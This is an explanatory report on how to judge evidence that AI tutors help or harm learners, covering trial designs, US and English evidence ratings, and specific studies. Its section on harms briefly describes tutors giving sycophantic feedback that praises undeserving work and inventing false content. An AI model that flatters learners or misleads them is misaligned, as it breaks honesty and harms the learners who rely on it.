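# Evidence standards for judging whether AI tutors help or harm learners

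## What an AI tutor is and what it means to say that it works

An AI tutor is software that converses with learners to teach them, using a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text). Schools, universities and governments are buying these tutors while researchers are still testing them, and the trials reported in 2026 have had conflicting results. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) found that eight weeks of lessons with a guided mode of Google's Gemini raised pupils' mathematics scores in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found very small gains from a two-year programme in Tennessee that added an AI tutor to a practice website, and the website would probably have produced about the same gains without the tutor. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found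 that University of Maryland students whose courses included a tutor ended with lower grades.

All three were randomised trials, in which chance determines who is offered the tool. Their results could differ this much without anyone having made a mistake, because the researchers tested different products on different learners and compared them with different alternatives.

### Four products under one name

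*Homework Helper or AI Tutor?*, from the SCALE Initiative, a research group at Stanford University, treats "AI tutoring" as a catch-all term, and the term covers at least four quite different things.

The AI tutor that most pupils have used is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that nobody has configured for teaching. A pupil who types in a homework question gets a full answer. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data in which nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion. How a chatbot affects learning depends heavily on what the pupil asks it to do. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports that the undergraduates surveyed used AI a great deal,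 both for tasks likely to help them learn, such as making practice quizzes, and for tasks likely to harm their learning. They also reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about students' accounts of their own use.

A guarded tutor gives hints and questions before, or instead of, full answers. One example is Khanmigo, the product in the Tennessee trial. It appears in a chat window beside the exercises on Khan Academy, a mathematics practice website, and responds to a stuck pupil with a hint or a question about the problem on the screen. Someone has to choose whether a tutor is guarded. In the Maryland trial, each instructor selected the course materials that the assistant drew on and could set it either to explain directly or to tutor.

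In a third arrangement, the model writes and a person decides what to send. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested this with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, a chat opened, a model called LearnLM drafted each message, and an expert human tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. They most often stepped in over pacing, because the model kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience.

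Voice tutors for early reading listen to a pupil read aloud and respond. Boston University (2026) describes one of them, Amira, as giving real-time feedback on decoding (turning letters into sounds), fluency, vocabulary and comprehension. *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that Amira had contracts with ten US states by late 2025. Much of the engineering goes into making speech recognition accurate, because young children speak differently from adults and their classmates are reading aloud nearby.

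These products also differ in how much a human is involved. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, also from Stanford, ranks tutoring models from a human tutor with software in the background to a child alone with a program, and finds less evidence as human involvement decreases. A result from one end of this range does not transfer to the other. The UK trial is good evidence about LearnLM with an expert tutor vetting every message, but much weaker evidence about LearnLM by itself, because without the tutors it would have kept asking the impatient pupils questions.

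Tutoring software is much older than language models. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier programs, called intelligent tutoring systems, as working in two loops. Within a problem, the program checked each step and offered hints that grew more explicit if the pupil stayed stuck. Between problems, it chose the next one using its estimate of the probability that the pupil had mastered each skill, which it updated after every answer (a technique called knowledge tracing). People wrote the hints in advance. The program could mark an answer wrong and show a stock hint, but it could not respond usefully to a question its designers had not foreseen and, with few exceptions, could not discuss why an answer was wrong. A language model composes its reply on the spot and can respond to the pupil's own words, but nobody has read the reply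 beforehand. Vanacore and colleagues add that language models invent content, help too much, and are so far poor at judging what a pupil already knows, which the older systems did well.

### What would have happened anyway

A tutor works if learners do better with it than they would have done without it. Researchers call what would have happened without the tutor the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because a pupil who uses the tutor for a term cannot also spend that term without it.

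Without a tutor, the eight pupils in an invented class would score 44, 52, 52, 56, 64, 68, 68 and 76 on the end-of-term mathematics test, an average of 60. The tutor in this example adds exactly three points to the score of anyone who uses it.

Now suppose the pupils choose whether to use the tutor, and the four strongest sign up. They would have averaged 69 without it, and they average 72 with it. The four who don't sign up average 51. Comparing users with non-users therefore shows an advantage of 21 points, 18 of which existed before anyone used the software.

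Real studies often have this problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week did better on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But they may have been keener on mathematics, and Barshay points out that the study cannot separate that explanation from an effect of the tutor. Schwartz notes that most research on Amira likewise compares pupils who spent more time on the program with pupils who spent less.

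Random assignment deals with the problem by taking the choice away from the pupils. There are 70 ways to draw four names from a class of eight. Averaged over all 70 draws, the gap between the two groups is exactly the three points that the tutor added, because the differences in prior strength cancel. But a single draw can still be unlucky, so a trial also needs many pupils. If the draw gives the tutor to the pupils who would have scored 52, 64, 68 and 76 without it, they start ten points ahead of the rest on average, and the study will report a gain of 13. In a class this small, chance alone typically creates a gap of seven or eight points, more than twice the tutor's effect. With 800 pupils and the same spread of scores, that gap is about 0.7 of a point.

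A gain of three points means little to someone who doesn't know the test, so researchers restate it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. In the invented class, the pupils' distances from the average of 60 are 16, 8, 8, 4, 4, 8, 8 and 16. The squares of these distances average 100, and the square root of 100 is 10, so the standard deviation is 10 points. A gain of three points is therefore an effect size of 0.3 SD. If the scores had been spread twice as widely, the same gain would have been 0.15 SD.

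Human tutoring is a useful benchmark. The SCALE Initiative puts the average effect of human tutoring at 0.29 to 0.37 SD, or three to four points in the invented class. On the same scale, the Sierra Leone estimate is a gain of 2.6 points, the Tennessee estimate is a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 points over a school year, and the Maryland estimate is a loss of 2.9 to 3.7 points.

### Doing well with help

All of this assumes that the test measures what the pupils have learned. With an AI tutor in the room it may not.

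Suppose the tutor in the same class is replaced with a chatbot that gives full answers. The lottery happens to produce two evenly matched groups of four, each of which would have averaged 60 without the chatbot. On practice problems, the four pupils using the chatbot average 80, and the others average 60. On a paper test at the end of term, with no devices allowed, the chatbot group averages 57. A study that looked only at the practice scores would report a 20-point gain for a product that had reduced its users' learning by three points.

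*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in a university course on mathematical proof, students randomly assigned earlier access to AI help scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the rest. On a midterm without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference.

The same thing happened in the UK trial, where the tutor did help. Right after a chat with the supervised model, 93.0% of pupils answered the same question correctly on their second attempt, compared with 65.4% of those who had read a pre-written hint. On the first question of the next topic, which pupils attempted without help, the figures were 66.2% and 56.2%. The advantage therefore shrank from about 28 percentage points to 10 once the help had stopped.

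The gain does not always disappear when students work without the tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.32 SD on assessments that students had to complete without AI, most of them supervised pen-and-paper exams.

### How a tutor could do harm

A tutor that fails to help wastes money and time. Some failures are worse than that, and they need different evidence to detect.

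The plainest harm is that pupils learn less than they would have without the tutor. This probably happens through offloading, where the tool does the thinking that the exercise was meant to make the pupil do. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

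Dependence is a lasting reduction in what a learner can do, or tries to do, without the tool. A lower score on an end-of-term test can show that a pupil learned less that term, but it can't show that, a year later, the pupil no longer attempts a hard problem before opening the chatbot. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) is otherwise favourable to these tools but lists possible dependence among the concerns about them. Most trials so far have been too short to establish whether AI tutors cause it.

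A tutor can also tell pupils things that are false, and how often this happens varies widely with the model and the task. The UK tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages, whereas Vanacore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which experts rejected between 25% and 47% of the hints written by a much older model, GPT-3.5. Sycophantic feedback, which agrees with or praises a pupil when the work does not warrant it, is harder to catch because it may contain no factual errors to count.

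Time with a tutor also takes time away from other things, which may include good teaching. In the Maryland trial, students with access to the tutor participated much less in the online activities their instructors had set, such as discussions and quizzes. Those who used the tutor were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, although this compares students who chose to use it with students who did not.

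Finally, a tutor may widen the gaps between pupils while the average improves. Suppose that in the invented class it adds six points for each of the four strongest pupils and none for the other four. The average gain is still three points, but the gap between the two halves of the class grows from 18 points to 24. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might happen. It studied an AI reading platform given to primary pupils in two US school districts. Among the children left to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it, and those who did were more likely to be high achievers already. At Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. A tutor can also narrow gaps. Goblins, which can talk with pupils in Spanish and six other languages, appears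 to have reached some pupils who are usually hard to engage, including English learners.

### What a standard of evidence has to settle

Someone who hears that a tutor raises achievement, and has to decide whether to believe it, needs answers to these questions:

1. Did a lottery decide who got the tutor, and if not, what else could explain the difference?
2. What were the other learners doing in the meantime?
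3. How many of the learners who were offered the tutor used it, and how much?
4. Did they take the test without it?
5. How often does the tutor mislead pupils or flatter them, and who has checked?
6. How big is the effect compared with what else the school could have done?
7. Has anyone found the same result with new learners?
8. Is the product now on sale the one that the researchers tested?
9. What proof do public buyers ask for at present?
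10. What would an evaluation have to contain before a school system could reasonably spend money on the strength of it?
11. Which claims about AI tutors does the evidence already support?

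## How education research ranks studies, and how AI tutor studies fare

Governments and charities were grading education studies long before AI tutors went on sale, and companies now quote the grades in their advertising. A grade such as "Tier 2" is a much better guide to how well the researchers ruled out other explanations for their result than to whether the product is worth having.

### Four tiers in American law

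The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal law on schools, requires some federally funded activities to be "evidence-based" and sorts evidence into four tiers. The U.S. Department of Education (2023) uses the same four tiers in its competitive grants. The requirements below follow *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (American Institutes for Research, 2019).

| Tier | Name in the law | What it takes |
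|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | A well-designed randomised trial |
| 2 | Moderate | A well-designed quasi-experiment, or a randomised trial that lost many of its participants |
| 3 | Promising | A correlational study with statistical controls, or a Tier 2 design whose groups were not shown to be alike at the start |
| 4 | Demonstrates a rationale | A research-based account of why the product should work |

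The top three tiers also require at least one study to find a statistically significant benefit, meaning a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. For Tier 1, American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019) also requires that no other causal study found negative effects that override the benefit. Studies that found no effect do not rule out a Tier 1 rating.

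In a large study, very small gains can be statistically significant. The gap expected by chance between two groups is about 0.7 of a point when they are drawn from 800 pupils, but only 0.07 with 80,000. In the larger study, a gain of 0.2 of a point would count as significant, although no teacher would notice it.

The tiers also matter less in law than their names suggest. Education Week (2016) reported that the Act treats the top three alike as evidence and lets the states decide how to use them. Where nothing meets any of the three, the fourth tier is often enough, as long as someone keeps evaluating the programme. A company can therefore call a tutor "evidence-based" under the Act before anyone has measured whether pupils learn from it.

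### The What Works Clearinghouse

The usual definition of "well-designed" comes from the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education studies and is part of the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education. Version 5.0 of the Clearinghouse's handbook, from 2022, sets out a series of checks for reviewers.

They first check how pupils ended up in each group. If a lottery decided, they next check attrition, the loss of pupils between the lottery and the final test, because it can leave the groups no longer comparable. Suppose a lottery assigns a useless tutor to the pupils in the invented class who would score 44, 52, 68 and 76. The other four would score 52, 56, 64 and 68, so both groups would average 60. If the weakest pupil using the tutor gets fed up with it and misses the test, the remaining three average about 65, and the tutor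 seems to have added five points.

Reviewers therefore check how many pupils a trial lost overall and whether one group lost more than the other. The handbook's limits combine the two figures and are meant to keep the resulting distortion to about 0.05 SD, given certain assumptions about who leaves. A trial within the limits can earn the top rating, "meets standards without reservations".

A trial that lost too many pupils must show that the remaining pupils in each group were similar at the start, and so must any quasi-experiment. A starting difference of up to 0.05 SD, or half a point in the invented class, is acceptable without correction. Researchers must adjust statistically for a difference between 0.05 and 0.25 SD. If the difference is above 0.25 SD, or two and a half points, the study fails. The highest rating either kind of study can receive is "meets standards with reservations".

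Studies of either kind also fail if they have a confounding factor, which is something other than the tutor that only one group had. If one enthusiastic teacher takes every class that uses the tutor, and other teachers take the rest, nobody can separate the software's effect from the teacher's.

The top three ESSA tiers require a favorable result, but a Clearinghouse rating does not, so a sound trial of a harmful product can get the top rating. The Maryland trial found lower grades, so it could not put the tutor in any of those three tiers, though it could in principle rate highly with the Clearinghouse.

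The Clearinghouse's future became doubtful in 2025. In February the Trump administration cancelled dozens of the institute's contracts, including contracts for the Clearinghouse's work, and in March it laid off most of the institute's staff. The handbook is still in use because researchers outside government can apply it themselves. A team at Stanford was judging AI studies by version 5.0 in November 2026.

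### England's padlocks

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays independent teams to evaluate programmes in English schools, gives each trial zero to five padlocks for how secure its finding is. Reviewers score the design, the attrition and the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a trial of that size would probably find. The lowest of the three scores sets the starting rating. To earn five padlocks, a study must be a randomised trial that could detect an effect of 0.2 SD and lost no more than 10% of its pupils. Reviewers can then remove padlocks for other problems, for example if pupils in the comparison group gained access to the programme.

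Counting the minimum detectable effect guards against the common mistake of reading "we found no effect" as "there is no effect" when the trial was too small to detect one. But 0.2 SD is still a large effect for recent AI tutor trials. A trial that could only just detect it would usually miss a gain like the 0.06 to 0.08 SD in Tennessee.

A trial that found no effect can receive five padlocks, and the Foundation reports the size of the effect separately. In its research summaries, it also gives padlocks to whole topics, such as one-to-one tuition. Those padlocks describe a body of studies and are not evidence about any particular product.

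None of the three rating systems is enough to decide whether a school should buy an AI tutor. A tutor can pass every check even if the study compared it with something no school would choose, such as pupils sitting idle. Harms that the researchers did not measure do not affect the rating, and the rating does not lapse when the company replaces the language model inside the product. A rating mostly reflects the strength of the evidence, but the Institute of Education Sciences advises educators to also weigh the evidence's relevance to their own pupils and setting, and their capacity to run the programme.

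### What is left after screening

Stanford's SCALE Initiative keeps a repository of papers on AI in education and has twice searched it for studies that meet standards based on the Clearinghouse's. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) accepted 20 of 818 papers. (K-12 is the American term for primary and secondary school.) In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published an update covering 868 more papers, dated October 2025 to June 2026.

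Only 201 of the 868 studies were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. Many papers in this field describe how people use AI, or report technical work on the software, without estimating the effect on learners.

Next, a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 185 papers from 1 to 3 on eight points drawn from the Clearinghouse handbook, including how people were assigned to groups, whether the groups were alike at the start and whether their make-up changed during the study. A score of 1 on any point ruled a paper out, which left 81. The team then added 16 papers that it had found while preparing the update but had not scored with the model.

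Researchers assessed these 97 papers using a questionnaire based on the same handbook. If the first reader was unsure about a paper, two more read it. They accepted 32, about one in 27 of the papers they began with. With the 20 from March, that makes 52.

Forty-two of the 52 concern tools for students and 12 concern tools for teachers or tutors, with two papers in both groups. Most of the new studies took place in universities. As of March, no accepted study of a student tool had taken place in US schools. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) overstates this by wrongly claiming that none of the 20 studies took place in US schools. One of the 20 tested software that suggests replies to human tutors, with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils.

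By November there were five studies of student tools in US schools, and they make a thin basis for a national purchase:

- Two are quasi-experiments on Coursemojo, a reading and writing program for sixth-graders, with 2,045 and 2,771 pupils.
- One analyses 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics practice program, to see how students' work changed after ChatGPT came out. It did not test a tutor.
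- One is a trial with 58 high-school students, who learned some neuroscience from either an interactive AI platform or a static digital textbook.
- One is a trial with 6,997 pupils in 20 schools, which added an AI tutor to a mathematics practice platform. The tutor slowed the pupils' practice and did not improve their learning overall on a delayed test.

Only the last of these is a large randomised trial of an AI tutor. The 52 do not include the Tennessee and Maryland trials because both came out after June 2026.

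There is also very little evidence about what students retain. In the studies that Walker and colleagues cite for lasting gains, the follow-up test came between three days and a week later. The longest delay in their summary is 45 days, in a study of 85 Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test. Some courses ran much longer, including a five-month programming course in Taiwan, but a test at the end of a long course cannot show what students will remember the following year.

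Acceptance also doesn't mean that a study was big enough to give a precise answer. The new studies range from 20 to 28,833 participants. A trial that splits 20 people into two equal groups would earn no padlocks in England's rating system, because it can reliably detect only effects larger than one standard deviation, several times the benefit of human tutoring.

The review's method also has weaknesses, most of which Fesler and colleagues acknowledge. The repository consists mainly of preprints, papers posted online before peer review. In October 2025, 87% of its contents came from a single preprint archive, so the reviewers may have missed good studies published elsewhere. The language model ruled out 104 papers in the November round, and some may have been sound studies that no researcher then read. In the March round, the reviewers had to disregard the model's scores on two of the eight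 points because it consistently marked papers too harshly.

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helped fund the review, and two of the accepted studies come from Google's LearnLM team. Nothing in the published method suggests favouritism, and the review reports many results unfavourable to AI. A buyer comparing Google's products with others should still know about the connection.

Companies have begun to present acceptance as an award. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* says that Stanford "recognized" the company's 2025 trial as one of only 20 high-quality causal studies. The Stanford team had judged how well the trial was designed. Human tutors vetted every message in that UK trial, so Eedi's planned American trial, with at least 500 students, should be more informative about the product the company now wants to sell.

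### How motivation can look like a tutor's effect

The study of Goblins, the AI mathematics tutor used in Arizona, shows how many other explanations a Tier 2 design leaves open. Accelerate, a non-profit that funds tutoring research, commissioned it as one of a group of studies following about 21,000 students in 14 states. All were quasi-experiments designed to meet the Tier 2 standard, and Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every one, including those with disappointing results. That promise is valuable because a buyer who sees only the successes cannot tell how many failures there were.

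In the Deer Valley school district, teachers decided which pupils used Goblins. The district encouraged them to use it with struggling pupils, but some teachers assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it. Barshay reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils on the year-end test. Accelerate translated this into about three extra months of learning. About half of the 6,000 pupils reached two problems a week, but only 6% used the program for at least half an hour a week.

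Motivation could produce the whole difference, even among pupils with the same earlier scores. In a hypothetical group of 6,000 pupils who all got the same score in last year's test, half are keen on mathematics. The keen pupils learn a little more over the year whatever software they have, and finish 2.2 points ahead of the others on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

All 6,000 pupils now get a tutor that has no effect on learning. Three-quarters of the keen pupils solve two problems a week, and so do a quarter of the others. This gives 3,000 regular users, half of all pupils, as in Arizona. Keen pupils make up 75% of the regular users and 25% of the rest. The regular users therefore finish ahead by half of the 2.2-point gap between keen pupils and the others, or 1.1 points (0.11 SD).

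The groups in this example pass the Clearinghouse's check on starting differences perfectly because that check can only cover measured differences. Measured differences could matter too, since the handbook requires no correction for a starting gap of 0.05 SD, nearly half the effect reported for Goblins.

Goblins reports on its website that its own analysis found about three extra months of learning among pupils who solved one or two problems a week and more than six among those who solved ten. Motivation can also produce this pattern, so it does not show that the tutor caused the gains. If the heaviest users in the imaginary district are all keen, they will finish 1.65 points ahead of the pupils who were not regular users, compared with 1.1 points for regular users as a whole, even though the tutor has no effect.

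Goblins says the university compared users with similar classmates who had the same teachers. That would be a real improvement because it removes differences between teachers, but the results could still reflect differences between a pupil who works through the problems and a classmate who does not.

Bias could also have made the estimate too low. Teachers who followed the district's advice gave Goblins to pupils they were worried about, and they may have known things about those pupils that were not reflected in the previous year's scores. If those pupils were heading for a bad year, the true effect could be larger than 0.11 SD. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, which Accelerate hopes to commission, but it is weak evidence for any particular gain.

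Before the results came out, the company was advertising an "ESSA Tier 2 peer-reviewed study". The study appeared in October 2026 as a working paper, which researchers usually share before peer review. The Tier 2 label may well be fair, but few people reading the advertisement will know that a study can qualify for it even if the tutor has no effect.

### The case against ranking

Ilkka Tuomi, who studies technology and the future of education, thinks this way of ranking evidence is wrong for AI. Tuomi accepts that existing studies suggest some positive effects, but concludes that they should not guide policy or practice because their methods and concepts have serious problems. Tuomi's more fundamental objection is to what researchers measure. Tuomi argues that AI is a new type of technology because it interacts with how people think, communicate and share knowledge, so educators have to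 rethink what they mean by "learning outcomes" before they can know what evidence they need.

Tuomi also criticises the belief that personalised AI will revolutionise education, arguing that it rests on a methodological confusion and on too narrow a view of what education does for society. Tuomi names the confusion after Benjamin Bloom, the psychologist whose 1984 paper challenged schools to find group teaching as effective as one-to-one tutoring.

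Writing lessons show why this argument is serious. A trial could show conclusively that a tutor improves timed, handwritten essays. If most adults soon write by directing and correcting an AI, the skill measured in that trial would become less important, but the trial would keep its high rating because no check in the Clearinghouse handbook would detect the change.

The complaint about quality also has support. A critique published by the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, describes a literature contaminated by poor quantitative studies, in which one retracted paper had been cited hundreds of times. But poor studies are at least as good a reason to apply standards strictly as to give them up. The Stanford reviewers used the standards to exclude two-thirds of the papers they read.

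Random assignment works with any outcome researchers measure, which is the best reply to the objection about outcomes. In one of the trials that Walker and colleagues accepted, secondary-school teachers in Türkiye received an AI assistant. The trial included 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils. Average exam scores did not change, but the pupils became less motivated and less confident. A study that measured only exam results would have missed this decline, and without random assignment it would have been unclear whether the AI caused it.

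Tuomi is right that a school cannot use a ranking of methods to decide what its pupils ought to learn, but wrong to set the existing trials aside for that reason. After the school has chosen an outcome, it still needs to know whether the tutor caused a change, and the old hierarchy is good for judging that. Cong-Lem's *Rethinking evidence-informed policy and practice in the age of generative artificial intelligence* similarly argues that evidence-informed models remain valuable but need recalibrating.

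Abandoning trials carries a practical danger. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, summarises a warning from the education researcher Ben Williamson that AI companies' own prototype tests and measurements are already challenging or replacing independent evaluation. If schools stopped asking for trials, they would probably get those company tests rather than the broader kind of evidence that Tuomi wants.

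School systems are already making decisions about AI while the argument over evidence continues. Accelerate notes that New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students. If the existing trials were ignored, officials would still make such decisions, but they would rely more on recommendations like the one from Deer Valley's administrators, who said "We have to have this" in an on-camera comment about Goblins.

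## Compared with what: the teaching that the tutor replaces or adds to

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends as much on what the comparison group did as on the tutor. The same AI tutor can therefore have several true effects, depending on what it is compared with.

Suppose the invented class can stay an extra hour after school each week. Pupils who spend the hour with an AI tutor average 63 on the end-of-term test. The school could have used the hour in other ways, and in this example it knows what pupils would have scored with each.

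| What the pupils would otherwise have done | Average score | Effect of the tutor | What this effect helps a school decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone home | 60 | +3 | Whether to run the extra hour at all |
| Had an ordinary lesson with a teacher | 62 | +1 | Whether to give lesson time to the tutor |
| Used practice software without AI | 62.5 | +0.5 | Whether to pay more for the AI |
| Worked with a human tutor | 63.5 | −0.5 | Whether the AI can take over from human tutors |

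The company selling this tutor could truthfully advertise a gain of three points. But a school that already uses the hour for practice software would gain half a point by switching, and a school that employs human tutors would lose half a point.

### Extra lessons compared with no extra lessons

A World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, compared normal lessons plus an AI tutor with normal lessons alone. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. Students of about 15 practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs at a shared computer and began each session by typing in a prepared prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor. Teachers walked around the room and kept the pairs on task but did not teach. A lottery among students at nine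 schools who had asked to take part gave places to 657, and the other 671 had only their normal lessons.

The students with places scored 0.24 SD higher in English and 0.21 SD higher on their schools' own English exam, which covered more than the sessions had. The trial's headline figure of 0.31 SD is less useful because it comes from a test that also covered AI and digital skills. The sessions had introduced students to Copilot and its risks, and the comparison group had no such introduction.

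Even the English result cannot be attributed to Copilot alone, because the programme offered 18 hours of extra English with a computer, a partner and a trained teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues cite an earlier after-school programme in India that used adaptive software without a language model and raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi. That programme ran for four and a half months, so the two are not directly comparable, but extra time with software can produce gains of this size without a chatbot. The Nigerian trial is useful to a government deciding whether to open its computer rooms after school, but it is weak evidence for using Copilot in them.

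The trial also had attrition well outside the What Works Clearinghouse's limits, with about 36% of students offered places and 50% of the others missing the final test. The effect remained positive when the researchers assumed, pessimistically, that the surplus test-takers in the Copilot group were its best students. The result was more sensitive to the choice of schools, and the estimated effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD without the largest one. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure from the original data. This makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't make up for the missing students' scores.

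### Lessons with the tutor compared with ordinary lessons

Google's trial in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Guided Learning mode within existing mathematics lessons. It covered 48 classes at 12 schools, with 1,763 pupils. A lottery within each school and year group chose half the classes to use the tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the rest continued as usual. Teachers in both groups had received the same five to six hours of training from the researchers before the lottery.

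*Teaching with Gemini* reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly half a standard deviation. The Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind, so the estimate depends on how the analysis accounts for earlier scores. The gain is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant with no adjustment, and 0.317 SD when each group's progress is measured from its own starting point. All three estimates are positive, but a buyer should not treat 0.258 as precise.

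Stronger pupils gained most, with the benefit growing by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. Pupils in grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (by 0.078 SD), while those in grade 8 did about 0.35 SD better. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so this difference needs testing again. The researchers suspect that weak reading holds some pupils back, although starting reading scores did not predict how much a pupil gained.

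Keeping lesson time the same removes one rival explanation, but several others remain. In the Gemini lessons, teachers set objectives, wrote opening prompts and led a discussion at the end. Pupils worked in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes, and swapped roles each lesson. Every school also had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that many teachers described changing from "lecturers" to "facilitators", which might help pupils whatever software they used. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of planned trials, describes the same teachers taking both kinds of class. That would have evened out differences between teachers, but some taught only one kind. The researchers present the result as the effect of an integrated approach in which the teachers' part was as essential as Gemini's.

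In a Harvard trial, an AI tutor replaced an entire lesson. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the trial, which the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran with 194 students in a physics course for life scientists. In one week, half the students studied a topic at home with a tutor that the course team had built on GPT, while the other half attended an active-learning class, in which students work through the material together with an instructor. The groups swapped the next week for a new topic.

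Students took a short test before and after each lesson. They started from the same level and averaged 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. In the preliminary analysis, they gained about twice as much from the AI lesson. Every student had both kinds of lesson, so differences in ability or motivation cannot explain the result. The class was also a demanding comparison, since Miller considered the course "very, very well taught".

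But the teacher was not the only difference, because students at home also worked alone and at their own speed. Kestin and Miller attribute the gains to personal feedback and self-pacing. The trial cannot separate their effects, and a textbook or recorded lecture also lets students set their own pace. The trial is most useful to a lecturer thinking of moving the introduction to a topic out of class, as Kestin and Miller recommend. It does not support cancelling the class, and Kestin said that AI tutors should not replace in-person teaching.

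### Comparisons with written hints and human tutors

The seven-week UK trial by Google and Eedi made two comparisons at once. It randomly assigned 91 pupils to see a pre-written hint when they got a question wrong on Eedi's mathematics platform, and 74 to get a live chat instead. The platform then randomly assigned each chat to either an expert tutor alone or the LearnLM model with an expert tutor vetting every draft.

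Supervised LearnLM beat the hints by ten percentage points on the first question of the next topic. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* estimates a smaller lead over human tutors working alone on that question, 5.5 points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. When pupils retried the question they had got wrong, the results for supervised LearnLM and human tutors were within two points of each other.

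The comparison with hints is flawed because the researchers counted a chat as a hint if the pupil cancelled it before the first message arrived. The platform showed these pupils a hint instead. Pupils who cancel may be less patient or less interested than those who stay. If so, their answers lowered the figure for hints, and part of the ten-point lead reflects which pupils cancelled. The comparison between the two kinds of chat does not have this problem, because pupils could not tell which kind they were about to get.

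Both sides of that comparison had an expert tutor, so it can help a tutoring service decide whether to give its tutors AI drafts, but not whether to replace them. The service would also need to know whether the drafts let each tutor help more students. When asked about the model's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 tutors (82.4%) chose supporting several students at once. The trial could not measure how much time the drafts saved, because tutors moved between chats with and without them during the same lessons. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the measured difference between the two kinds of chat would understate the drafts' effect.

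The trial's audit of errors also needs careful interpretation. Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered or replaced the other 926. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of these changes, clarity for 33.6% and tone for 19.5%. Tutors found the five factual errors mentioned earlier when they reviewed the changed drafts after the trial. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The tutors found nothing harmful.

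The published error rate of 0.1% is those five errors divided by all 3,617 drafts, but the tutors had reread only the 926 they had changed, so an error that a busy tutor missed during the trial would not have been counted. LearnLM also had unusually good information because the platform supplied the question, the correct answer with an explanation, and the likely misunderstanding behind the pupil's mistake. A chatbot has none of this when it helps with homework that nobody has prepared for it, so its error rate could be much higher.

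### The argument about media

Education researchers argued about such comparisons decades before chatbots. In 1983 the educational psychologist Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared teaching by television, computer and other media with ordinary lessons. He concluded that a medium delivers teaching but does not cause learning, much as a lorry delivers food without making it nutritious. When pupils learned more from a new medium, he attributed the gain to better teaching methods, more careful preparation or novelty. The advantage tended to shrink when the same person had prepared both versions of the lesson.

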